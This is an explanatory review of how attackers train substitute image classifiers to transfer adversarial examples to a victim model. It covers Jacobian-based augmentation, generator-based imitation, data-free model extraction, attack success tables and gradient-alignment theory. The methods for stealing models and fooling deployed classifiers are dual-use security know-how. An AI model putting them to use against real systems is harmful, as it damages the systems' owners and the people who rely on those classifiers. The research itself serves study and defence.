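# Training Substitute Classifiers for Adversarial Transfer: Objectives Beyond Matching the Victim's Labels

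## Substitute models, imitation and adversarial transfer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or 43 kinds of traffic sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows a network's internal weights can compute a small change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network assign the wrong class. An attacker who lacks the weights can train a second network to imitate the first, compute the change on the imitation, and submit the altered picture to the original.

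Researchers call the original network the victim (also the target or the oracle) and the imitation the substitute or surrogate. A change computed on the substitute often misleads the victim too, which is called adversarial transfer, but less reliably than it misleads the substitute. In an experiment on German traffic signs in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), more than 98% of the altered images misled the substitutes used to compute them, but only 64% to 69% misled the victim. Most training methods proposed for substitutes since then aim to narrow that gap.

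### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A neural classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the probabilities are from the desired answers.

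Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a given network misclassify it, and found that networks with different numbers of layers or different training images also misclassified some of the altered images. In their tests on MNIST handwritten digits, the rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of models.

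Later work mostly sets a maximum size for the change in advance, called the perturbation budget and written ε. A digital image usually stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Because the limit applies to the largest single change (the maximum norm, or L∞), the attacker may alter all the values at once, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

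In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to show why such small changes suffice. Suppose the model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, the output rises by εmn. For fixed ε and m, this effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

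Budgets differ considerably between experiments, and success rates at different budgets are not comparable. Papernot and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, or about 77 of the 255 steps, which leaves a black-and-white digit readable but would ruin a photograph. The budget also doesn't describe the limits a real attacker would face. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the fixed-budget setting a toy game for basic research. The setting is practical because the altered image can be given the correct class of the unaltered one, so nobody has to label it again.

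### Computing the perturbation

The standard attacks rely on the input gradient: the derivative of the loss with respect to each value in the image. Its sign at a given pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes one step of the full permitted size in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

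Here x is the image, y its correct class and J the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM), introduced by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips the image to within ε of the original. They changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same procedure started from a random point near the image.

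In the form given here, all of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class and changes the image to lower the loss for that class. Goodfellow's example is an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who must be mistaken for someone with access. Targeted attacks demand more of a substitute because the victim has to make one particular mistake.

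The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that cause the desired mistake in the victim, though papers differ on which inputs they count. Papernot and colleagues used "success rate" for the share that misled the substitute and "transferability" for the share that misled the victim. More recent papers on transfer attacks normally measure success rate on the victim.

### The label-matching loss

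To train a substitute S, the attacker submits images x₁, …, xₙ to the victim V and records its outputs. A hard label is the predicted class alone. A soft label is the whole list of probabilities. With hard labels, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log S_{v(x_i)}(x_i)$$

where v(xᵢ) is the class that the victim predicts for image xᵢ, and the subscripted S is the probability that the substitute gives to that class. The loss is zero when the substitute gives the victim's class a probability of one on every image. With soft labels the sum runs over all K classes, each weighted by the victim's own probability for it:

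$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(x_i)\,\log S_k(x_i)$$

The hard-label loss is a special case of this, where the victim's top class gets a probability of one and every other class gets zero. Some papers call it the discrimination loss.

Suppose, for example, that the victim gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One substitute reproduces these numbers exactly, and another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both predict the right class. The hard-label loss is 0.51 for the exact copy and 0.22 for the other, so training on hard labels favours the second substitute, even though it is overconfident and no longer shows that the second class was more probable than the third. The soft-label loss is 0.90 for the exact copy, the lowest possible value, and 1.05 for the other.

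Both formulas compare outputs at the images the attacker has submitted. Neither has a term for how the output changes when an image changes slightly, although the attack depends on this.

### Accuracy, agreement and transfer

A substitute "generalises" if it does well on inputs outside its training set, but doing well can mean three things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates the first two. Accuracy is the share of new inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. Agreement, which the paper calls fidelity, is the share on which it predicts the same class as the victim, right or wrong. One of the paper's victims correctly classified 95.75% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A flawless classifier would agree with that victim on only 95.75% of the images, because it would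 not repeat the victim's mistakes.

Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of one victim on the same labelled Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, varying only the random elements of training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of FGSM examples computed on the victim, and 60.2% of random-noise images. Where two copies disagree, at least one must differ from the victim. High agreement on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the altered images that an attack relies on.

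The third achievement is transfer: adversarial examples computed on the substitute also change the victim's prediction. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, define it for a set of images X by counting those for which

$$V(x) \neq V(x + \delta_x)$$

where V(x) now stands for the victim's predicted class and δₓ is the perturbation computed on the substitute. Dividing by the number of images gives a rate. This is the quantity that matters to the attacker, and neither accuracy nor agreement guarantees it.

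High agreement between two networks does not guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer between them. Two MNIST networks trained by Szegedy and colleagues had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, so both were right, and hence agreed, on at least 96.8% of the test images. Yet the larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the adversarial examples computed on the smaller one, and the smaller misclassified 20.3% of those computed on the larger. The low rates are partly due to the method, which searches for the smallest change that misleads one network and so leaves little margin for misleading another. The perturbations computed on the larger network were also slightly bigger, which may explain part of the difference between the two directions. Even so, agreement is symmetric, so it cannot account for a difference between directions.

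The evidence that more accurate substitutes produce more transferable adversarial examples is mixed. In the traffic-sign experiment, Papernot, Jha and colleagues found that adversarial examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.42%. They concluded that accuracy and transfer were not strongly correlated, but three substitutes is a small sample. In the same paper, they compared nine network designs on MNIST, and the more accurate substitutes mostly did transfer better. The best had 82.81% accuracy and 75.74% transfer, while one with 71.25% accuracy reached only 43.48% transfer. The correlation across all nine works out to about 0.88. A substitute that has barely learned the task is a poor basis for an attack, but among substitutes that have learned it, accuracy predicts transfer only roughly. For example,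 the two designs with accuracy nearest 71% differed by 11 percentage points in transfer.

A substitute that gave the same output as the victim on every possible input would share its accuracy and its mistakes, and every adversarial example would transfer. But there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and an attacker sees the victim's labels for a few thousand of them at best. Many substitutes fit those labels equally well, and their input gradients can differ considerably. The attacker can choose more informative inputs for the victim to label, or add a term to the training loss that favours some of these substitutes over others.

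### What the attacker has to work with

How much an attacker can do about this depends on what the victim returns and which images the attacker can submit. Goodfellow points out that researchers use "black box" inconsistently for many kinds of partial access, and asks them to state the access they assume.

With soft labels, each query returns a probability for every class. Of the usual settings, this one gives the attacker the most information, and it also permits attacks without a substitute. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that estimates the input gradient by slightly raising and lowering each input value and measuring how the probabilities change. A full estimate takes 6,144 queries for one step on one small colour image. A substitute needs queries only during training, after which the attacker can compute any number of adversarial examples without querying the victim.

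With hard labels, the attacker learns only the winning class from each query and cannot tell a narrow decision from a clear one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues chose this setting because they thought it more realistic. Some services also return confidence scores, but only for the top class or the top few. Whatever the victim returns, the attacker usually has a query budget, a cap on the number of inputs submitted, because queries may cost money or attract attention.

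An attacker needs images to query the victim with, and some attackers have no real data. Jagielski and colleagues assume the attacker has the victim's own training images without the labels, which is a strong assumption in the attacker's favor. Papernot, Jha and colleagues started from 150 MNIST test images in one experiment and from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad in another, and expanded these sets with synthetic variants. They also tried querying with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the victim was built to classify. An attacker with no real images therefore has to generate useful ones, and much of the work on data-free attacks concerns how to do that.

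Finally, the attacker may be unable to query the victim at all before the attack. With no victim labels to match, the attacker can only train an ordinary classifier for the same task on independently collected data and hope that the victim shares its weaknesses. Goodfellow writes that such an attacker relies "somewhat on luck", whereas one who can query the victim may improve the odds by imitating it more closely. Without queries, the attacker can improve the odds only by choosing a kind of substitute whose adversarial examples tend to transfer to many victims.

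## Copying labels, from queried images to generated ones (2016–2020)

Early work on substitutes kept the label-matching loss and focused on which images to send to the victim. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues started from a few real pictures and used the half-trained substitute to choose the next queries. By 2020, other researchers were training a second neural network to generate queries on which the substitute and victim disagree, in some cases without using any real pictures.

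### Adding images along the substitute's gradient

The method of Papernot and colleagues, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, runs in rounds. The attacker collects a small set of images, such as ten pictures of each digit, and chooses a network design that suits the task. The victim labels the images and the attacker trains the substitute on them. The attacker then makes one altered copy of each image, adds the copies to the set, has the victim label them, and trains the substitute again from scratch. If X_ρ is the set of images in round ρ, the next set is

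$$X_{\rho+1} = X_\rho \,\cup\, \big\{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{v(x)}(x)\big) : x \in X_\rho \,\big\}$$

Here v(x) is the victim's label for x, and the gradient measures how the substitute's probability for that class responds to each input value. The gradients for all the classes form the Jacobian matrix, hence the name. The step size λ was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round doubles the set, so 100 hand-drawn digits become 6,400 images after six rounds.

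The gradient points in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest. Papernot and colleagues had the intuition, which they did not prove, that a model needs more labelled examples where its output varies more, so queries in these directions should show where the victim switches from one class to another. An adversarial example has to cross this decision boundary. They wrote that they had designed the technique to approximate the boundary with few queries, not to maximize the substitute's accuracy.

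Taken literally, the formula's plus sign moves each image to raise the substitute's probability for the class the victim has already given it. A small step in that direction usually leads away from the boundary, whereas FGSM moves the other way. When Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) restated the rule for a comparison in *MAZE*, they used the gradient of the loss instead, which has the opposite sign.

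The direction of the steps may matter. In their second paper of 2016, Papernot and colleagues reversed it every three rounds by multiplying λ by −1, and the copy's agreement with a neural-network victim on MNIST test digits rose from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggested that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the permitted range, where clipping spoils them. But the reversed steps also move images towards the boundary, which would explain the gain equally well, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

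The same paper limited the doubling to the first σ rounds. In each later round, the attacker picks κ images at random (by reservoir sampling) and alters only those. Starting from n images, ρ rounds then need n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries instead of n·2^ρ. With 100 initial images, three ordinary rounds and 400 images in each later round, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Agreement fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, which was still higher than with the original rule.

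### What researchers believed about the loop

The best-known test was against a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST, with an accuracy of 94.97%. The substitute seeded with 150 MNIST images reached 81.20% accuracy, and the one seeded with trackpad drawings reached 67.00%. With FGSM at ε = 0.3, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered using the second. These rates include the roughly one in twenty digits that the victim would have got wrong anyway. Although the first substitute was 14 points more accurate, its transfer rate was less than six points higher.

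In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which bears more directly on the choice of images, Papernot and colleagues tripled the step size λ from 0.1 to 0.3. The substitute's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but transfer at ε = 0.25 fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. The placement of the queries can therefore halve transfer while barely changing accuracy. At ε = 0.5 transfer fell by only about three points, perhaps because so large a change misleads the victim even when its direction is poor.

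They also looked for direct evidence that the substitute had become sensitive to the same input changes as the victim. For 10,000 test digits, they compared the sign of the input gradient at each pixel in the two networks. The signs matched more often than chance in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and the match improved over the rounds. A chi-squared test rejected independence for all nine substitute designs, but the test score was a poor guide to transfer. The design with the lowest score (61,403) transferred best, and the one with the highest (88,813) came sixth. More consistent with their account, substitutes that transferred poorly had fewer pixels at which the signs often matched.

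The loop also changed how researchers tested defences. One defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST victim this way with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples computed on the victim itself misled it only 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute misled it 38.54% of the time. The defence had made the victim's gradients useless near the training images without moving its boundary far enough, an effect they called gradient masking, but the substitute's gradients were still useful. When they trained the victim with ε = 0.3, both attacks at the same ε succeeded on only about 1% of images.

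According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers went on to treat a defence's resistance to the attack as evidence that it holds in the black-box setting. This inference is risky because a defence will also resist the attack if the substitute is bad.

On harder images, the substitute was often very inaccurate. Kariyappa and colleagues ran six rounds of augmentation from 100 real images against a CIFAR-10 victim with 92.26% accuracy, and the substitute reached 25.11%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it reached 17.16%, whereas a substitute trained only on random noise reached 77.68%. (On CIFAR-10, training on noise gave 10%, the same as guessing.) They attributed part of the failure to queries that stay too close to the initial images; a few small changes to a picture of one car will not produce a picture of a different car.

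### Training a generator to find disagreement

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Imitation Attack*, replaced the fixed step with a trained one. Their generator is a network that takes a real picture x and outputs a change G(x), which gives the altered picture x̂ = x + G(x). The victim labels x̂. The generator and the substitute then train on the same quantity in opposite directions, an arrangement that comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, the quantity is

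$$\max_G \min_S \; -\,v(\hat{x})\log S(\hat{x}) \;-\; \big(1-v(\hat{x})\big)\log\big(1-S(\hat{x})\big)$$

where v(x̂) is the victim's label and S(x̂) is the substitute's probability for class 1. If the victim's label is 1 and the substitute gives that class a probability of 0.9, the value is 0.11. If the substitute gives it 0.1, the value is 2.30. Training pushes the generator towards altered pictures with high values, and pushes the substitute to lower the value on those same pictures.

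This is still the hard-label loss, written for two classes, and only the location of the queries has changed. (Some later methods also change the loss, for instance by giving more weight to points near the boundary.) A hard label changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the generator can learn only from the substitute's side of the formula. In effect, the generator learns to produce adversarial examples for the substitute, and the victim then labels them.

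The size of the changes matters too. Let r₁ be the largest change the eventual attack may make to a picture, and r₂ the largest change the generator may make. Zhou and colleagues require r₁ ≤ r₂, because otherwise the attack would use pictures farther from the originals than any on which the substitute has been corrected. They also want r₂ to be small, since a narrower search needs fewer queries. They argue that if the substitute gave the victim's label for every picture within r₂, an attack through it would succeed as often as a white-box attack, which is computed on the victim itself. No finite set of queries can check that premise, because it covers every point around each picture. In practice, they also didn't strictly enforce the limit r₂, but added a term to the generator's loss that penalizes large changes to the picture.

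For the main test, they attacked VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They split the 10,000 test images into 9,500 for training the imitation and 500 for evaluating the attack. Training took about 1,800 queries per image, or about 17 million in all. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50, another standard network, in the ordinary way on the victim's training set. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier.

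| Attack | Untargeted: white-box | Untargeted: ordinary substitute | Untargeted: imitation | Targeted: white-box | Targeted: ordinary substitute | Targeted: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.87 | 39.29 | 81.30 | 41.42 | 8.22 | 32.65 |
| BIM | 98.96 | 47.27 | 97.06 | 67.82 | 14.38 | 62.56 |
| PGD | 67.44 | 30.25 | 67.02 | 28.17 | 6.39 | 25.57 |
| C&W | 97.69 | 38.66 | 70.40 | 68.60 | 20.78 | 45.43 |

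With BIM, the imitation comes close to the white-box attack. The targeted result is more impressive, since the imitation reaches more than nine tenths of the white-box success rate and the ordinary substitute only about a fifth. Relative to the white-box attack, the imitation does worst with C&W, which leaves the same narrow margin as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest-change search.

Some of these details should be read with caution. The difference between 97.06% and 98.96% is at most ten of the 500 images. The BIM changes computed on the imitation were about 13% larger on average than those computed on the ordinary substitute. White-box PGD did much worse than white-box BIM with changes of similar size. The two procedures are nearly the same, so their settings probably differed, and the figures are best compared within a row. None of this could explain the gap between 47% and 97%.

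The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. The ordinary substitute was trained on 50,000 labelled images and made no queries, while the imitation was trained on the victim's outputs for about 17 million queries. The experiment shows that queries and the game together help a great deal, but not how much the game contributes, because no substitute was trained on the same number of outputs for randomly altered images.

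Another test in the paper compares two methods that both query the victim. Zhou and colleagues ran Papernot's loop from 200 MNIST images with no limit on queries, and the substitute reached 80.43% accuracy. BIM examples computed on it fooled the victim 14.08% of the time, against 71.03% for the imitation, which was 97.68% accurate. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 2.31% and 64.50%, but the loop's substitute was only 29.83% accurate, so the comparison mainly shows that the loop failed to learn the task. The MNIST comparison is better evidence for the game, although the imitation was also more accurate there.

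These rates for Papernot's loop are far below the 84.24% from the MetaMind test, partly because the attacks changed the images less. In the MNIST comparison, the average FGSM change had a length of 5.10 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.18 gives about that length, whereas the MetaMind test used shifts of up to 0.3.

Training the substitute takes many queries. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with the Boundary Attack, which uses hard labels and no substitute, and which took about 1,940 queries for each CIFAR-10 image. The query budget for training the substitute would cover roughly 8,800 such attacks, so the substitute saves queries only for an attacker with more images than that. However, the Boundary Attack needed changes to the image about two and a half times as large.

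### Doing without real images

Several methods from 2020 drop the real pictures, and the generator makes a whole image from a list of random numbers, z. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *DaST* (data-free substitute training) that without real pictures, the generated images may cover only a small part of the input space and only a few of the victim's classes. The substitute then learns nothing about the rest.

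Their remedy was to give the generator a separate branch for each class and to add a term that rewards it for producing the class requested:

$$L_G = e^{-d(V,S)} + \alpha\, L_C, \qquad L_C = -\log S_n\big(G(z,n)\big)$$

Here d measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, n is the requested class and α is 0.2. The exponential, which the imitation attack also uses, keeps that part of the generator's loss between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues had found that an ordinary loss fluctuates because the substitute often learns faster than the generator. Ideally, the second term would use the victim's output, but an attacker can't compute a gradient through the victim, so they use the substitute's output instead. This is circular early in training, when the victim may assign a single class to images that the substitute spreads evenly over ten.

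The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the problem remained. The substitute reached 25.15% accuracy when trained on the victim's probabilities and 20.35% when trained on hard labels. Yet BIM examples from the probability-trained substitute fooled a VGG-16 victim 59.71% of the time, slightly more than the 59.18% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. This contrasts with the earlier MNIST results, in which the less accurate designs mostly transferred worse.

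The scores are also unstable. When Zhou and colleagues changed the substitute's design, the BIM success rate ranged from 31.70% for ResNet-18 to 93.13% for VGG-13, whose design is close to the victim's. FGSM using the same VGG-13 succeeded only 6.87% of the time. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 59.18% here but 47.27% in the group's other paper, against the same victim design and with perturbations of the same average size. DaST's own scores also differ between papers, so a lead of half a point over the baseline means very little.

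Kariyappa and colleagues had a different aim in MAZE. They wanted a copy that does the victim's job equally well, which researchers call model stealing or model extraction, and they assumed that the victim returns soft labels. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(V\,\|\,S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(x)\,\log\frac{V_k(x)}{S_k(x)}$$

This is the soft-label loss minus a quantity that depends only on the victim, so training the substitute on either has the same effect. In the earlier example, where the victim's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the exact copy now scores 0 and the overconfident copy 0.16. The subtraction matters when training the generator. With the plain soft-label loss, the generator could score well by producing images the victim is undecided about, even if the substitute already matched the victim on them.

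To raise the divergence, the generator needs to know how the victim's output responds to changes in the image. Kariyappa and colleagues estimated this from queries (zeroth-order gradient estimation), but tried a few random directions instead of every input value in turn. For each direction u, they recorded how the loss L changed when a generated image x moved by a tiny step h. Averaged over m directions of length one, the estimate is

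$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d\,\big(L(x+hu_i)-L(x)\big)}{h}\,u_i$$

where d is now the number of input values. The generator has millions of weights, and estimating a gradient for each would take far too many queries. So they estimated it for the image, which has 3,072 values on CIFAR-10, and used ordinary calculus to carry it back through the generator, whose weights the attacker knows.

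Even so, this step uses most of the query budget. In each cycle, one update of the generator takes 11 queries per image and five updates of the substitute take one each, so 11 of every 16 queries serve only to choose images. The gradient estimate seems good enough. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the generator the victim's true gradient, accuracy improved by 3.8% on average at reduced budgets and by a negligible amount at 30 million queries.

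At that full budget, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 89.85% accuracy, compared with 92.26% for the victim and 25.11% for a copy trained with Jacobian augmentation. A copy trained on the victim's labels for real photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection, reached 82.56%. These differences are large, but the budgets were very unequal, since six rounds of augmentation from 100 images take only 6,400 queries. The paper mentions adversarial examples as one reason for stealing a model but does not measure transfer.

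Kariyappa and colleagues also gave the attacker 100 of the victim's training images and added a term that rewards the generator for staying close to them. This cut the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on traffic signs. The generated pictures also began to resemble cars and signs. Evidently, a generator rewarded only for disagreement between the victim and the substitute produces many images that do little to help the substitute classify real ones.

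*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) uses the same game but measures the disagreement between substitute and victim with the ℓ₁ distance, the sum over all classes of the absolute differences between their logits. It makes this change because of how the KL divergence behaves when the two models nearly agree. There, the divergence is roughly the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap also halves the gradient, and the generator's training signal weakens as the substitute improves. The ℓ₁ distance is proportional to the gap, so its gradient doesn't shrink in this way. In the paper's measurements, the KL gradient with respect to the image shrank considerably as the substitute's accuracy approached the victim's.

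A victim that returns probabilities doesn't reveal its logits, but the attacker can nearly recover them:

$$\text{logit}_k(x) \approx \log V_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log V_j(x)$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits up to one unknown constant. The formula sets this constant so that the average logit is zero. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give logits of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

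*Data-Free Model Extraction* reports significantly higher accuracy with ℓ₁ than with KL, and later results mostly support this. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) found a 3% gain from ℓ₁ over KL on soft labels, and *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) adopted both the ℓ₁ loss and the logit formula, neither of which is useful with hard labels.

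### Instability and collapse

Ordinary training minimizes one loss on a fixed set of images. In these games, every update of the substitute changes which images the generator should produce, and every update of the generator changes the images on which the substitute trains, so training can fail to converge. DaST includes its exponential and its class term to address this problem.

The shared objective does not reward variety. The generator's score is an average over the images it produces, so it can score highly by producing many versions of one image on which the models disagree strongly. In GANs, this failure is called mode collapse. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) criticizes the generator loss in *Data-Free Model Extraction* for not directly promoting class diversity and for depending on estimated gradients through the victim.

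*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) trains a new generator for each batch of images, rather than one generator for all of them, then stores the images and discards the generator. It stops training each generator after a few steps so that the images do not fit the current copy too closely, and applies standard image alterations so that they are not simply adversarial examples for that copy.

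Once the substitute has learned one kind of image, the generator moves on to another, and the substitute may forget the first. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore stored the victim's answers and trained the substitute on them again, which required no extra queries. This raised accuracy by 7.3% on average, about twice the gain from using the victim's true gradient at reduced budgets, so forgetting was probably a larger problem than lacking the true gradient.

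A different response is to train the generator and the substitute separately. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) describes an earlier method that did this to make convergence more stable, but objects that a GAN has to be trained again for every victim, which is slow and produces poor images. It instead uses a pre-trained diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned from a very large collection of pictures. This approach is data-free only in the sense that the attacker collects no data.

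The critics were all proposing replacements, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the older games, but the problem has lasted. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) still addresses generated images that shift from one round to the next, and combines stored answers with an ensemble of substitutes to limit forgetting. Each substitute is trained with cross-entropy on the victim's top class, the same loss that Papernot and colleagues' hard-label setting called for in 2016.

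## Why agreeing on labels does not ensure transfer (2018–2021)

The methods described so far query the victim on different inputs, but they all train the substitute to match the victim's outputs on those inputs. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found that whether a perturbation transfers also depends on the two models' input gradients, specifically whether they point in similar directions and how quickly those directions change as the image changes.

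### What full agreement would guarantee

Zhou and colleagues' argument for their imitation attack applies more generally. If the substitute and the victim predict the same class for every image within the budget ε of an image x (the perturbation ball), then any image in that ball that the substitute misclassifies gets the same wrong class from the victim. This holds for both targeted and untargeted attacks, regardless of how the attacker computed the perturbation.

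Queries can't establish this much agreement. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, so the ball around a small photograph with 3,072 colour values can hold 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits.

Agreement on nearly all of the ball doesn't ensure transfer either. If the victim is right everywhere in the ball and the substitute is wrong on 1% of it, a random sample of the ball would show about 99% agreement. But the attack searches specifically for images on which the substitute is wrong, and none of those will fool the victim.

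Yang and colleagues proved in *TRS* (2021) that agreement on ordinary images carries over to adversarial examples if the two kinds of image have similar distributions. The two models disagree on at most a fraction 2η + ρ of the adversarial examples. Here η is the higher of the two models' error rates on ordinary images, and ρ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that an ordinary image and an adversarial example fall in any given set.

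But a successful attack makes ρ large. The substitute misclassifies ordinary images with probability at most η. If the attack always fools the substitute and the altered images keep their correct class, the substitute misclassifies adversarial examples with probability 1. So ρ is at least 1 − η, and the limit on disagreement is above 100%.

### An example with two input values

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the victim predicts the sign of x₁. The attacker queries the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and receives the labels + and −. A substitute that predicts the sign of x₂ fits both labels. But the victim's score depends only on x₁ and the substitute's only on x₂, so their gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between their input gradients, is 0. If the attacker uses this substitute to move the point (0.3, 0.3) by a distance of 0.5, the point ends up at (0.3, −0.2),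 which changes the substitute's prediction but not the victim's.

Any substitute that predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ also fits the two labels if w₁ + w₂ is positive, which is true for half of all possible weight directions. For example, weights of −0.6 and 0.8 fit both labels, but the similarity is −0.6, so the attack moves the point away from the victim's boundary.

The attacker can deal with this by choosing among the substitutes that fit the labels. A common choice is the one with the largest margin, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest labelled points. Here that substitute predicts the sign of x₁ + x₂, and its similarity to the victim is 0.71. The same step of 0.5 now moves the point to about (−0.05, −0.05), which changes both models' predictions. The attack must move the point 0.42 to reach the victim's boundary, compared with 0.30 for an attack computed on the victim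 itself.

Preferring the largest-margin fit helps, even though it adds no information about the victim, because that fit lies in the middle of the range of directions that fit the labels. Whichever of those directions the victim uses, the middle one is at most 90 degrees away, while an arbitrary fit can be almost 180 degrees away.

Alternatively, the attacker can choose a better third query, such as (1, −1), where the sign of x₂ gives the label − and x₁ + x₂ is zero. The victim labels this point +, which rules out the sign of x₂ and leaves only directions within 45 degrees of the victim's. The largest-margin fit to all three points is the victim itself. A third query at (2, 2) would have ruled out nothing, since every weighted sum that fits the first two labels also labels that point correctly.

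### The first-order approximation

In real classifiers the gradient differs from one image to the next, but for a small enough step, the same geometry applies. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from a linear approximation of the victim's loss near an image x with correct class y:

$$\ell_V(x+\delta, y) \approx \ell_V(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell_V(x,y)$$

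The attacker doesn't know the victim's gradient, so the best available step of length ε follows the substitute's:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell_S(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_S(x,y)\|}$$

Substituting this step into the approximation gives the increase in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta \ell_V \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_V(x,y)\|\,\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. Gradient similarity is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that the transfer attack achieves. With a similarity of 0.2, the attacker needs a step five times as long for the same increase, as far as the approximation holds.

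FGSM and its variants use only the signs of the gradient, so the fraction is slightly different for them. If p is the share of the victim's summed absolute gradient that comes from input values where the two models' gradient signs match, the attack achieves 2p − 1 of the white-box increase. A share of 60% therefore gives a fifth of the effect. The sign test of Papernot and colleagues gave every pixel the same weight, but a matching sign matters more where the victim's gradient is large. This may be one reason why the test was a poor guide to transfer.

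A low cosine similarity may still be far above chance. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.2 means the models have a good deal in common.

The approximation is reliable only for small steps, or for models whose loss is nearly linear in the input. It also predicts an increase in loss, while the attacker needs a change of class. A victim that is very confident about an image may not change its prediction even after a large increase in loss.

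### What Demontis and colleagues measured

Demontis and colleagues related transfer to three quantities. The size of the victim's input gradient and gradient similarity, which they call gradient alignment, both appear in the formula. The third is the variance of the substitute's loss at a given input when the attacker retrains the substitute on different data from the same source. If this variance is large, the attack exploits features of the loss that depend on the attacker's particular training images, and the victim is unlikely to share those features.

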